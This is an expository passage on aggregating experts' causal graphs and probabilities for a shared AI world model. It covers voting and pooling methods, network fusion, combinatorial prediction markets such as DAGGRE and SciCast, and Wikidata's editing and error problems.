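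The agency could instead vote on one link at a time and reject any link that would close a loop. As the earlier example showed, whoever sets the order of the votes may then decide the outcome. Fixing the order in advance takes that power away from the chair. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) presents a method that pools opinions first on which variables are linked, then on colliders and then on the remaining directions, and undoes any step that creates a loop. Voting on the most popular links first would also be reasonable, but it wouldn't help with Ada, Ben and Cleo, because their disputed links all have two votes.

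A different approach is to choose the loop-free graph that differs least from the experts' graphs overall. For each candidate graph, the agency counts the links on which it differs from each expert's graph and adds up the counts. For Ada, Ben and Cleo the lowest possible total is four, and only their own three graphs achieve it, so a tie-break decides which expert's graph the agency adopts in full. This approach also lets opinions on one link affect whether another is included, so an editor who cares about a single link may gain by misreporting their views on the rest.

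Finally, the agency could accept a dictator for the structure only. Bradley and colleagues think it may sometimes be acceptable for one trusted expert to draw the graph while everyone contributes to the numbers. But if that expert leaves out an arrow, nobody else can give a number for it.

For a shared model with hundreds of variables, the best of these options seems to be to date the variables and decide each causal link by ordinary majority. A voting threshold high enough to rule out loops would leave such a model with almost no causal links, and letting a dictator decide would lose most of the benefit of having many editors.

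### Averaging the probabilities

Voting reduces each expert's graph to a list of yes-or-no answers. The alternative is to combine the experts' probabilities, as betting market prices also do, and infer the structure from the result. The simplest method is the *linear pool*, a weighted average. Bradley and colleagues explain that only this method satisfies two natural conditions. The combined probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and be zero if every expert considers the event impossible.

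Suppose that two experts agree that drought and conflict are independent. The optimist gives each a probability of 0.2 and the pessimist gives each 0.8. The probability of both together is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the optimist and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the pessimist, and the average is 0.34. But the averaged probabilities of drought and of conflict are 0.5 each, so independence requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average contains a dependence that neither expert believes in. If the experts' probabilities are p₁ and p₂ for drought and q₁ and q₂ for conflict, the discrepancy is

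(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) / 4

which here is 0.6 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.09. It disappears only if the experts agree about the probability of drought or about the probability of conflict.

This dependence makes some sense, because a person who doesn't know which expert to trust should take a drought as evidence for the pessimist, and should therefore think conflict more likely. Under the average, learning of a drought raises the probability of conflict from 0.5 to 0.68. That is a reasonable forecast but a misleading guide to action, since both experts think that ending a drought would do nothing for peace.

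Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in the 1980s that many ways of combining probabilities can fail to preserve independences that everyone agrees on. They concluded that it was unreasonable to require this. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the independence rests on a shared judgment about causes, and they seem to be right for a model that an AI uses to recommend interventions.

Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show how far the problem extends. A Bayesian network that matched a linear pool would generally need a link between every pair of variables, even if all the experts had drawn the same sparse graph. Nor would some other formula solve the problem. Call a description that fixes the value of every variable a scenario, such as drought, peace, a poor harvest and no famine. They prove that no method can do all of the following:

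- preserve every independence between two of the model's basic events on which all the experts agree;
- make the relative probability of two scenarios depend only on the experts' probabilities for those two;
- adopt any opinion that all the experts share;
- avoid a dictator.

One method comes closer than the linear pool. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the experts' probabilities for each scenario *s* instead of adding them:

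P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on sum to 1, and the results are rescaled so that the probabilities also sum to 1. With equal weights, this is a geometric mean. The optimist gives drought and conflict together a probability of 0.04 and the pessimist gives 0.64, so the geometric mean is √(0.04 × 0.64) = 0.16. The other three scenarios (drought alone, conflict alone and neither) also have a geometric mean of 0.16. After rescaling, each scenario has a probability of 0.25, and drought and conflict are still independent.

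But the independence can disappear once the model includes a common effect. Suppose the experts add famine and agree on its probability except when drought and conflict both occur, where one expert puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The logarithmic pool reduces the probability of scenarios on which experts disagree, so the combination of drought and conflict gets 0.096 before rescaling instead of 0.16. After rescaling it gets 0.17, whereas independence would require 0.20.

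Bradley and colleagues state that geometric averaging fails to preserve independence, because they require every agreed independence to survive. Pennock and Wellman prove that it preserves all *Markov independencies*, in which a variable is independent of everything else in the model once certain other variables are known. The two results are compatible because Pennock and Wellman's test is less strict. Chains and forks contain Markov independencies, which geometric averaging preserves. In a collider, the two causes are independent only while their effect is unknown. This is not a Markov independency, so geometric averaging may destroy it.

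A Bayesian network that represents a logarithmic pool may therefore need a link between any two variables that share an effect in somebody's graph. The famine model, for example, could need a link between rainfall and conflict that no expert drew. The logarithmic pool is also easy to sabotage. It multiplies people's probabilities together, so anyone with a positive weight can eliminate a scenario by giving it a probability of zero.

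### Structure first, then numbers

Bradley and colleagues recommend that the experts first agree on a graph, using one of the methods above, and then combine their probabilities for one variable at a time, given its parents in that graph. If all the experts think two variables are causally unrelated, and the graph reflects this, averaging cannot reintroduce a dependence between them.

This method also requires fewer numbers from people, because a graph with missing links needs fewer than a table of every scenario. The numbers are easier to think about too, since few people have an opinion on the probability of high rainfall, low yields, little conflict and severe famine all at once. The agency can also give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict, which a linear pool of whole scenarios doesn't allow.

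Combining experts' probability tables one at a time can give different results depending on which way an arrow points, even if the experts' beliefs stay the same. Pennock and Wellman illustrate this with two events, which we can suppose are a rise in interest rates and a rise in inflation. One expert thinks that interest rates will rise with probability 0.2, and that inflation will rise with probability 0.4 if they do and 0.6 if they don't. The other's figures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. If the arrow runs from interest rates to inflation, averaging each entry gives a probability of 0.525 that inflation rises. If both experts reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables without changing any belief, averaging gives 0.63. Pennock and Wellman prove that any method of combining tables separately has this defect unless it ignores unanimous opinions or lets one expert dictate the result.

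The result is a serious objection if arrows only show which variables are independent, because the choice between equivalent graphs is then arbitrary and shouldn't affect a forecast. It matters less if arrows represent causes, because the two graphs then describe the world differently and the experts have already chosen between them.

It is harder to decide what to ask an expert who lost the vote. Suppose the agency adopts an arrow from conflict to yields, against the advice of an expert who thinks poor harvests cause conflict. The agency then asks her for the probability of poor yields given conflict. By the earlier figures, she expects poor yields in 60% of the seasons in which she observes conflict. But if somebody started a war, she would expect poor yields in only 40% of seasons, the same as if nobody had.

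If she answers 0.6, her answer helps support an effect she denies. If she answers 0.4, she is in effect voting against the arrow again. She could also answer as if the agency's graph were right, but Bradley and colleagues find it unclear how anyone would derive such a number from her actual beliefs. The agency should at least tell its experts which question it is asking.

The first stage can also distort the second. If a high threshold removes a link that most experts believe in, the second stage has to assign numbers as if the two variables had no direct connection. Bradley and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a rule that avoids loops without being too strict or too permissive about links.

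### Experts who know different parts

So far every expert has had a view on every variable, but most people will know only part of a large shared model, and their graphs may fit together without a vote. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, work out when this is possible. Their models contain equations as well as arrows, so each model specifies the value a variable takes for any values of its causes.

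Two of these models are *compatible* if, for every variable whose causes both describe, one model gives at least as much detail as the other and doesn't contradict it. For example, if one expert draws an arrow from conflict to famine and another draws a path from conflict through blocked roads to famine, the second expert's account of famine can replace the first's, provided both predict the same amount of famine for any given level of conflict. The merged model takes the equation for each variable from the more detailed source. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model never contains a loop and that it preserves every causal path in the originals.

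They report that their method satisfies all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except equal treatment of "yes" and "no", which they consider unreasonable. But it merges only compatible models, so in practice it also fails the requirement to handle any combination of graphs. If one expert thinks that conflict causes famine directly and another thinks it does so only through its effect on the harvest, the models are incompatible and the method doesn't choose between them.

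What it does instead is give each possible model a probability. In one of their examples, the first expert thinks that conflict affects famine only through yields. The second thinks it affects famine directly, and the third agrees with the second but adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. A policymaker's confidence in the three is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The second and third models are compatible, which leaves four possibilities:

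| Who is right | Calculation | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only the second | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only the third | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| The second and third | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

Corruption appears in the models in the last two rows, so a campaign against it has about a 54% chance of addressing a real cause of famine. The calculation assumes that experts are right or wrong independently of each other, which is doubtful if they trained together or read the same reports. The number of possible models can also double with each additional expert.

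A good example of causal models that can be merged comes from the inquiry into the death of Peter Connelly, a child known to the British press as "Baby P", who died in 2007 after months of abuse. A causal model of the case divides into family life, social services and police, medical care, and the courts. These parts fit together because they all agree on the death itself, and every other variable they share has its causes in one part and serves as an input to others. For instance, social services decide whether the child is on the protection register, and doctors take that decision as given.

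Two models of radicalisation in American prisons are harder to combine. In both, radicalisation depends partly on disorder, but the causes of disorder differ. In the model of a Pennsylvania prison, they are corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom of movement. In the model of Texas prisons, they are rapid growth, deprivation and the use of inmates as guards. Alrajeh and colleagues loosen their definition so that the two can merge, assuming that each expert took the other's factors to be at some normal level. Neither expert said what would happen in a prison that is both corrupt and overcrowded, so the merged model leaves that case unspecified. An editor who filled the gap with a guess would be adding a claim that neither expert had made.

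Combining specialists' judgments can produce loops even when none of the specialists is wrong. *Expert Graphs* (Mazaheri, Jain and Bruck, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose cough could be caused by an allergy, a virus or cancer. Each specialist can compare only two of the three causes. The right comparison depends on unknown facts about the patient, such as exposure to asbestos, so each specialist averages over the possibilities.

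In a numerical example with three equally likely cases, the three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09 in the first case, and the same numbers in rotated order in the other two. Overall, each diagnosis has a probability of one third. Yet each specialist, comparing two of the diagnoses and reporting correctly, gives one of them a probability above 60%, and the three preferences form a cycle.

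Mazaheri and colleagues also give a test for opinions that no such story could explain. The specialists' probabilities around a circle of three diagnoses must add up to more than 1 and less than 2. The same condition limits what a missing specialist could say. If one specialist gives allergy 30% against a virus, and another gives the virus 30% against cancer, a correct third specialist must give allergy less than 60% against cancer. These links compare diagnoses and aren't causal arrows, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the famine model. But it's a reason not to treat a loop in pooled opinions as proof that somebody was careless.

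### Fusing whole networks

Computer scientists have also studied how to merge whole Bayesian networks automatically. They usually aim for a *consensus network* that implies two variables are independent only if every input graph does, and that is otherwise as simple as possible.

When the union of several people's causal graphs contains loops, reversing some of the arrows can remove them. Matzkevich and Abramson (1993) prove in *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* that finding the smallest set of arrows to reverse is NP-hard even for two graphs, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Minimising the number of new links that the reversals create is also NP-hard.

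Peña (2011), in *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, proves the same about finding the consensus network with the fewest parameters. He also shows that two input graphs can have several best answers that are not equivalent to one another. A group that agrees to "use the consensus network" may therefore have to choose between networks that make different claims. Small models may cause no trouble, but large ones require approximate methods, which can contain errors. Peña found that two procedures central to a standard method, which Matzkevich and Abramson had published in the 1990s, were incorrect, and he corrected them.

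The standard method puts the variables in a single order, redraws each graph so that its arrows follow that order (adding links where necessary), and keeps every link from every graph. Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, work through an example with four variables. With famine variables in place of their letters, the input graphs are:

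- rainfall → yields → conflict → famine;
- rainfall → yields → famine, and rainfall → conflict;
- rainfall → yields → famine, and conflict → yields.

Merging the three graphs in the order rainfall, conflict, yields, famine produces five of the six possible links. In all three graphs, rainfall gives no further information about famine once the yields are known. The merged graph loses even this point of agreement, because it allows rainfall to affect famine through conflict. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2026) calls the underlying requirement "all-or-nothing", because the merged graph must keep any dependence that appears in even one of the originals. In an open model, a single careless editor could therefore clutter everyone's graph. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026) reports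 that different merging orders lead to networks of vastly different quality.

Torrijos and colleagues therefore prune the merged graph. For each link, they count how many connections they would have to cut in each input graph to separate the two variables it joins, average the counts, and delete the links with the lowest averages. In the example, the link between conflict and famine scores only 1/3, because the two remain connected in just one of the three graphs once yields are held fixed. Deleting that link restores the independence that everyone agreed on. But the pruned graph doesn't settle the direction of any link. Equivalent graphs can have the arrow between yields and conflict pointing either way, so the agency still doesn't know whether a peace deal would help the harvest.

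Torrijos and colleagues tested their method by taking a known graph, making between 10 and 100 copies with random changes, and trying to recover the original. The method fully recovered artificial graphs of 30 to 100 variables. When they altered 16 published networks in the same way, it produced graphs close to the altered copies, but for 15 of the networks, a graph with no links was closer to the original than the method's result. They suggest that the random changes had removed or contradicted important features. The method did better on graphs that an algorithm had learned from separate samples of the same data source, where the consensus was more accurate than the average input. None of these tests used graphs drawn by people, whose mistakes are more likely to be similar.

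Other recent methods take a vote and then correct or complete the result. The method in *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) learns many small, overlapping graphs, takes a weighted vote on each link, and then removes any loops. In *CauTion* (2026), several structure-learning algorithms vote on every pair of variables, and a language model decides the cases where they disagree. On a network of 76 variables, the algorithms all agreed on 96.6% of the pairs and were right about 99.6% of those.

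The agreement is not very impressive, because only 112 of that network's 2,850 pairs of variables are linked. Most of the unanimous results must have been that two variables have no link, and declaring every pair unlinked would have been right 96% of the time. The algorithms disagreed about roughly 97 pairs, and the structure of the model may depend heavily on who decides how to treat those pairs.

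## Making editors bet on the links they add

An editor who votes for a false link loses nothing when the link misleads the AI. In a *prediction market*, people bet on future events and lose money when they are wrong. The prices serve as probabilities, so if a contract that pays $1 in the event of famine costs 30 cents, the market's probability of famine is 0.3. A *combinatorial* prediction market covers many related events and also lets people bet on how likely one event is given another. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how a crowd can use such a market to build both the structure and the parameters of a Bayesian network.

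### Paying for a change of probability

In an ordinary market, a bet needs two people who disagree. If only one person knows anything about locusts in a region, and everybody else is aware of that, nobody will bet against her and her knowledge never reaches the price. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solves this problem with an automatic partner that accepts every bet. The market always has a current set of probabilities, and anyone can change any of them. The change alters the editor's points in each possible scenario by this rule:

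a′ = a + b ln(x / p)

Here a is the number of points the editor would have had if the scenario came true, a′ is that number after her edit, p and x are the scenario's old and new probabilities, and b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is 100 and an editor raises the probability of famine from 0.5 to 0.8. If famine comes, she gains 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 47 points. If it doesn't, her score changes by 100 × ln(0.2 / 0.5), a loss of 92 points.

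She should therefore expect to profit only if she thinks famine is more than 66% likely. She also expects to earn the most by moving the market to the probability she actually believes. If she believes it is 0.8, moving the market to 0.8 earns her 19 points on average, while stopping at 0.7 earns 17 and going on to 0.9 earns 15. An editor who thinks she went too far can move the probability back and take the other side of her bet. The market's sponsor covers the difference in score between the first set of probabilities and the last, which is at most 69 points for a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5.

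Editors can also bet on one event given another. Suppose the market starts with the earlier probabilities of poor yields, 0.6 in conflict and 0.2 in peace. An agronomist who thinks conflict harms farming more than these figures suggest raises the 0.6 to 0.8.

| Scenario | Old probability | New probability | Change in her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and poor yields | 0.3 | 0.4 | +29 |
| Conflict and good yields | 0.2 | 0.1 | −69 |
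| Peace and poor yields | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Peace and good yields | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two conflict scenarios still add up to 0.5, so her edit leaves the probability of war unchanged, and she neither gains nor loses points if peace holds. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that only logarithmic rules have this property. Under a logarithmic rule, the points she gains or loses in a scenario depend only on that scenario's probability before and after the edit. The older quadratic rule also uses the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. An edit about wartime harvests would usually change that sum, and therefore her points in peacetime, unless the market also changed the probability of peace.

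All the editors change the same joint distribution, and after each change the software updates every other probability by Bayes' rule, so their probabilities can't contradict each other. Editors can also see one another's changes and bet against them, so nobody has to average their opinions, which has its own difficulties.

### The price of a new link

A market this flexible takes a lot of computation. Laskey and colleagues give an example of 18 linked questions from one of their markets. A table of every scenario would need more than 200 billion probabilities, while a Bayesian network needs about 1,500. To update the network, the software groups the variables into overlapping clusters, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster.

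In a chain from rainfall to yields to famine, each cluster is a pair of variables, with four combinations if each variable has two values. If an editor adds conflict as a cause of both yields and famine, the clusters grow to three variables and eight combinations. Each further variable doubles the number of combinations, so a cluster of twenty has more than a million. The software must also ensure that no editor could end up with negative points in any scenario. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun and Hanson, 2012) shows how to do this with an extension of the same algorithm. According to *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, an ordinary laptop could handle a thousand variables in clusters of up to about ten in a fraction of a second.

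*Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock 2012) shows which bets leave a network's structure unchanged. Broadly, they are bets on variables that already share a cluster. George Mason University ran DAGGRE, a market on world events, for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE allowed only bets of this kind. In an example from Overcoming Bias' *Combo Markets, Live!*, a user assumes that Syria will use chemical weapons and then raises the probability that foreign armies will fight there. A user who saw a connection between two events in distant parts of the network couldn't bet on it. DAGGRE's users could therefore change the strength of the model's dependencies, but not decide which dependencies it had.

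SciCast, which replaced DAGGRE and covered science and technology, eventually let users add links. When a bet didn't fit the existing structure, the software added whatever links the bet needed and required a minimum stake, which was larger if the new links made the largest cluster bigger. SciCast's designers had considered leaving the structure alone and making the closest change it permitted, but they rejected this because it could commit users to bets they would disavow.

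A minimum stake keeps out links that make little difference. Suppose an editor believes that conflict raises the probability of a cholera outbreak from 0.5 to 0.55. With b at 100, a bet on exactly that belief earns her half a point on average when there is conflict. If the smallest bet allowed is a move to 0.7, she should expect to lose more than four points, so she won't add the link. This gives some protection against a model filling up with tiny additions, though it also excludes weak links that are true. And because the stake depends on how much computation a link adds, a foolish link in a sparse part of the network may require a smaller stake than a sensible one in a dense part.

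Deleting links is harder than adding them, partly because of the points editors hold. A link between two variables lets an editor hold a different number of points for each combination of the variables' values. Once the link is deleted, the software can no longer represent some of those holdings. They still pay out when the events are settled, but the editor can't use them to back new bets. Laskey and colleagues consider this problem manageable.

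Laskey and colleagues are more worried about incentives. A missing link means exact independence, so before anyone can delete the link from conflict to famine, someone has to make the probability of famine exactly the same in war and in peace. Few people would bother, because correcting a probability from 0.31 to a true value of 0.30 earns an average of 0.02 points. They suggest a command that sets the exact values, an additional reward, or having the system cut weak links at its own expense. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, also raises the possibility of making users delete a link of the same cost whenever they add one. SciCast never needed to delete a link, so it didn't test any of these ideas.

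A larger or longer-lived model would need one of them. Otherwise, links would leave the network only when their questions were settled. The rest would accumulate until there was no room for more, and the structure would depend on who added links first. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that if users could add correlations between American election results until capacity ran out, they might produce "really weird models".

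### Participation and accuracy

| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | September 2011 to May 2013 | About 540 days from January 2014 |
| Questions | About 100 at a time | 1,200 in all |
| Participants | About 300 a month | 10,000 in all |
| Rewards | $3,000 a month, shared out by activity | Mainly points, with some payments and prizes |

SciCast attracted many people, but they entered an average of only 13 probabilities each, 130,000 in total. The project wasn't allowed to pay them when it began, according to Overcoming Bias' *Announcing*. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity later produced dramatic bursts of it, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. But paying for activity encourages people to bet often, whether or not they bet well, and a reader of Overcoming Bias had complained that DAGGRE's users could pick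 the easy questions. In November 2014 SciCast began four months of prizes for accuracy, with $2,250 for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135.

The prizes may have improved SciCast's accuracy. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports an average error of 0.3 without prizes and 0.1 with them, where a coin toss would score 0.5. By then, 619 questions had been settled. But a coin toss is easy to beat, and the questions that closed during the prize months may have been easier than the rest. Neither figure compares SciCast with a market in which nobody could add links, so they don't show whether the links helped.

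DAGGRE's main result has the same limitation. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012) reports that the market substantially beat a linear opinion pool in its first year, but that it was flat at the time, with no links between questions.

Berea and colleagues tested a structured forecast on one question, whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 2012. They drew a small network in which Greece could either withdraw or be ejected, with ejection depending on votes by Germany and the other members. They set some of the probabilities by hand and took others from DAGGRE. The network's average squared error was 0.00003, against 0.0025 for the market's direct forecast. Part of the gap arose because the market didn't allow forecasts below 1%, but with the same limit the network's error was still only 0.0001.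 This is very weak evidence, because the market's forecast was already below 10% when the comparison began and Greece stayed, so any method that moved faster towards zero would have had a lower error.

Both projects ended when they lost their funding from IARPA, which paid for SciCast in place of DAGGRE and then stopped. Wikipedia's *SciCast* records that a new sponsor was expected in the autumn of 2015 but had not appeared by January 2016. DAGGRE had also competed in a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA and lost to the Good Judgment Project, which collected people's probabilities directly and combined them by formula. *ACE Forecasting*, an account of that tournament, concludes that such surveys, combined with advanced algorithms, had surpassed prediction markets for collecting judgments.

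*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) tested whether a Bayesian network could improve on the formula, using 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project. For each forecast, the networks used up to four facts: the forecast itself, its distance from the group's view, the number of days until the question closed, and the forecaster's record. Martin scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case in which the event happened above one in which it didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

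The group formula scored 0.985 and the best network 0.940. Networks with links that an algorithm had learned between the four facts fit the data better than networks that treated the facts as unrelated, even after a penalty for complexity, but they predicted no better. The links joined features of forecasts, not events in the world, and Martin had to group continuous numbers into a few broad categories, which probably hurt the networks' performance. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether a link from conflict to famine would help, but it suggests that a group shouldn't assume that added structure will improve predictions.

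### Scoring bots that reason with people's links

The forecasting website Metaculus designed a more direct test. In August 2025 it introduced links between its questions as an experimental feature. The following February, *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026) announced a contest for people who drew these links.

Under Metaculus's (2026) rules for the Spring Cup tournament, every participant who created at least one link received a bot. The bots had the same design, but each used its own participant's links. Each bot forecast daily, and when its forecast on one question changed, it took the change into account in its forecasts on questions that depended on that one. Prizes would depend on how far each participant's bot outscored a baseline bot that had no links. On questions without links, a bot's score would equal the baseline's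 by definition.

SciCast's figures lack this comparison, which also tests links as a shared world model would use them, as input to an AI's reasoning. But the score is for a person's whole network, so a participant with twenty good links and one bad one has little reason to look for the bad one. Metaculus also expected the results to be noisy. The baseline may have been hard to improve on, too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the ordinary bots in the same tournament ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, although only 54 of those humans forecast on most of the questions. Metaculus does not appear to have published the outcome of the links contest, so it is unknown whether people's links made the bots more accurate.

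### Links that bets can't test

Even if the contest had shown that links improve forecasts, it would not have shown that scoring keeps false *causal* links out of a model. The scoring rule uses only the probabilities of scenarios, not the arrows. Reversing the arrow between conflict and yields leaves the probability of every scenario unchanged, so someone could reverse the AI's advice this way without any bettor gaining or losing points.

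Editors can profit from adding false links, such as the one between crops and milk when drought is missing from the model, because these links improve forecasts. Laskey and colleagues show 18 SciCast questions, half of which ask what the fourth edition of one report, the *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, would say about various trends. An editor could profit from linking two of those questions simply because the same people wrote both parts of the report.

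Planners need to know what their actions will change, while someone who only wants forecasts does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* presents a prototype in which users map forecasts, policies and trends and connect them by what Metaculus calls causal relationships. AI helps find connections that users may have missed. Metaculus plans to let several users edit a map at once, but the prototype doesn't yet allow this. If such a map uses links that have earned good forecasting scores, those scores are not evidence that acting on one variable will change another.

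A market can reward editors for getting the direction of an arrow right if it takes bets on experiments, such as the lottery for irrigation pumps. Suppose the pumps guarantee good yields, and an editor lowers the probability of conflict in districts with pumps from 0.5 to 0.33. If poor yields cause conflict, she earns an average of about 6 points per district, and if conflict causes poor yields, she loses about as much. For causes that nobody can randomize, such as wars and droughts, the market will still reward correlation.

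Bets on the effects of the agency's own choices can also mislead it. Hanson (2003) recommends estimates that depend on a decision, such as the chance of war if a particular person becomes president, because they give fairly direct advice. But suppose editors bet on the risk of famine if the agency pays for a peace deal, and push the estimate so high that the deal looks useless. The agency drops the deal, the market cancels the bets, and no editor loses money for having been wrong. Even when the agency goes ahead and the bets are settled, they can reward editors who are wrong about what caused the result. If the agency sends mediators only where fighting is already dying down, famine will be rarer in those places, and editors who bet on the mediators will win even if the mediators achieved nothing.

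The agency could respond by deciding, say, one case in ten by lottery and counting only the bets on those cases. Some bets on every option would then be settled, and the places with and without mediators in those cases would differ only by chance and by the mediation. The agency would have to accept that the lottery might not pick the option it thinks best, which is tolerable when choosing where to put a pump but perhaps not when distributing emergency food. The method helps little with decisions that come up only once, such as whether to recognise a new government.

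Editors can also expect to lose little by adding a false link if its cause is rare. Suppose the true probability of famine is 0.3 with or without locusts, and a company that sells pesticides raises the figure for locust years to 0.6. With b at 100, it can expect to lose 18 points in a locust year. If locusts come one year in ten, the expected loss averages less than 2 points a year, which the company may accept in exchange for influence over the agency's budget. Anyone who corrects the figure can expect to gain the same small amount, so they have little reason to do it. A larger b would raise both amounts, along with the sponsor's possible losses.

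Distant outcomes weaken the incentive further, because editors must wait for their points. They can sometimes take a profit early. If others later raise the probability of famine to 0.9, the editor who moved it from 0.5 to 0.8 can lower it to 0.69, and her two bets together will give her 21 points whether famine comes or not. But she earns them because other people came to agree with her, and they could all be mistaken. It would be safer to bet on intermediate outcomes, such as next year's yields in a study of how a reservoir affects famine over thirty years. Somebody would then have to judge how well next year's yields predict famine in thirty years, without a bet to check that judgment.

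Hanson's design assumes that someone can eventually verify every variable without much controversy. A variable such as "political conflict" would need a precise measure and an organisation to publish it, and the market would have to last long enough to pay out the bets. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gave the example of a question on whether Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone by the end of 2017. The market probability was then slightly more than 50%. SciCast closed about two years before the deadline.

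## Open editing with checks: Wikidata and other collaborative knowledge bases

Wikidata is a volunteer-edited database that voice assistants and search engines draw on. Unlike SciCast's participants, who risked points whenever they added a link, its editors risk nothing. Anyone can change it, even without an account, and changes normally take effect at once. Few of its links describe causes, but it is the largest open knowledge graph in both content and number of participants, according to *Navigating change* (Roszkowski, 2024). Researchers have also measured the errors its editors make and how well several attempts to catch them worked.

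### Items, classes and constraints

An *item* in Wikidata stands for one thing, such as Ada Lovelace, London or malaria, and a *property* is a kind of relation, such as "place of birth". A *statement* combines them, as in "Ada Lovelace, place of birth, London", and editors can attach a source to each statement. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports more than 113 million items by August 2024. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) gives a little over 10,000 properties.

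Some items are *classes*, which group other items. The property "instance of" connects the writer Douglas Adams to the class of humans, and "subclass of" connects humans to the wider class of persons. A program that follows both links can conclude that Adams was a person, although nobody entered that. Wikidata's structure depends mainly on these links. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) explains that Wikidata nevertheless doesn't separate them from its other contents. An editor changes a subclass link in the same way as a person's birthplace.

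A *constraint* is a rule about how editors should use a property. For example, a constraint on "notable work" lists the kinds of thing that can have one. The software reports statements that break a constraint but doesn't block them. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million violations of this type of rule, and many of the statements involved are true. Max, an animal actor, did appear in *The Mask*, but the list for "notable work" didn't include individual animals. Editors can also declare two classes *disjoint*, meaning that nothing can belong to both, as with concrete objects and abstract entities.

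### One new property and one class link

Only administrators and users with a special right can create a Wikidata property, and only after a public discussion. In May 2024 Anatole Gershman proposed a property called "has semantic role", which would record who or what takes part in a type of event. For example, a military offensive has an attacker and a defender, and throwing has a thrower, a target and a projectile. The proposal replaced five earlier ones. Its backers planned to use it to import roles from PropBank, a repository with over 11,000 descriptions of events and actions.

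The discussion on Wikidata's *Property proposal/has semantic role* began within half an hour. An editor called ChristianKl opposed the idea the same day because the example for throwing would not make clear that a pitcher is a person who throws. He also asked what the German town of Mittenwalde had to do with "purpose". Someone had apparently left a digit out of an item's number. Two days later Peter Patel-Schneider, who also studies errors in Wikidata, asked how the property would record that the Soviet Union was the attacker in a particular offensive and Nazi Germany the defender.

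In early June, before anyone could enter a statement using the new property, he found a more serious problem. The proposal was to treat some existing properties, such as "uses", as narrower versions of the new one. Wikidata has a statement that the 1983 Belgian Grand Prix used a certain racing circuit, so the change would falsely imply that the circuit was a semantic role of the race. Gershman had already accepted that he needed to be more careful about which properties to include, and promised to revise that part.

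Under Wikidata's rules, a proposal for a new property gets the status "ready" when it reaches consensus. A property creator or administrator can then create the property, but no sooner than a week after the proposal. Although no jury of experts decides, Roszkowski describes the process as institutional, with accepted rules and roles at each of its three stages, which he calls initiation, knowledge work and closure.

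Many property proposals are never approved. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Property proposal process*, a note on the project's task tracker, attributes this to proposals that are too specific to interest others and proposers who never return. Editors can also misuse properties that have been approved. Patel-Schneider and Doğan examined all 64 statements that used the property "metasubclass of" and judged at most ten of them valid.

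Editors can change a class link without a proposal, even when far more depends on it. In July 2024, Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed one parent from the class "group or class of chemical entities". This removed a source of contradictions for more than 3,000 subclasses and potentially affected over three million other items below them. They had good reasons for the edit, but a mistaken edit to the same link would have been just as easy. In a copy of Wikidata from May 2026, Peng and colleagues found that "film" was a subclass of "video work", which was a subclass of "video recording", described as a technique. The chain continued up to "condition", so an AI that accepted every link would conclude that the film *The Mask* is a condition.

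### Who builds the hierarchy

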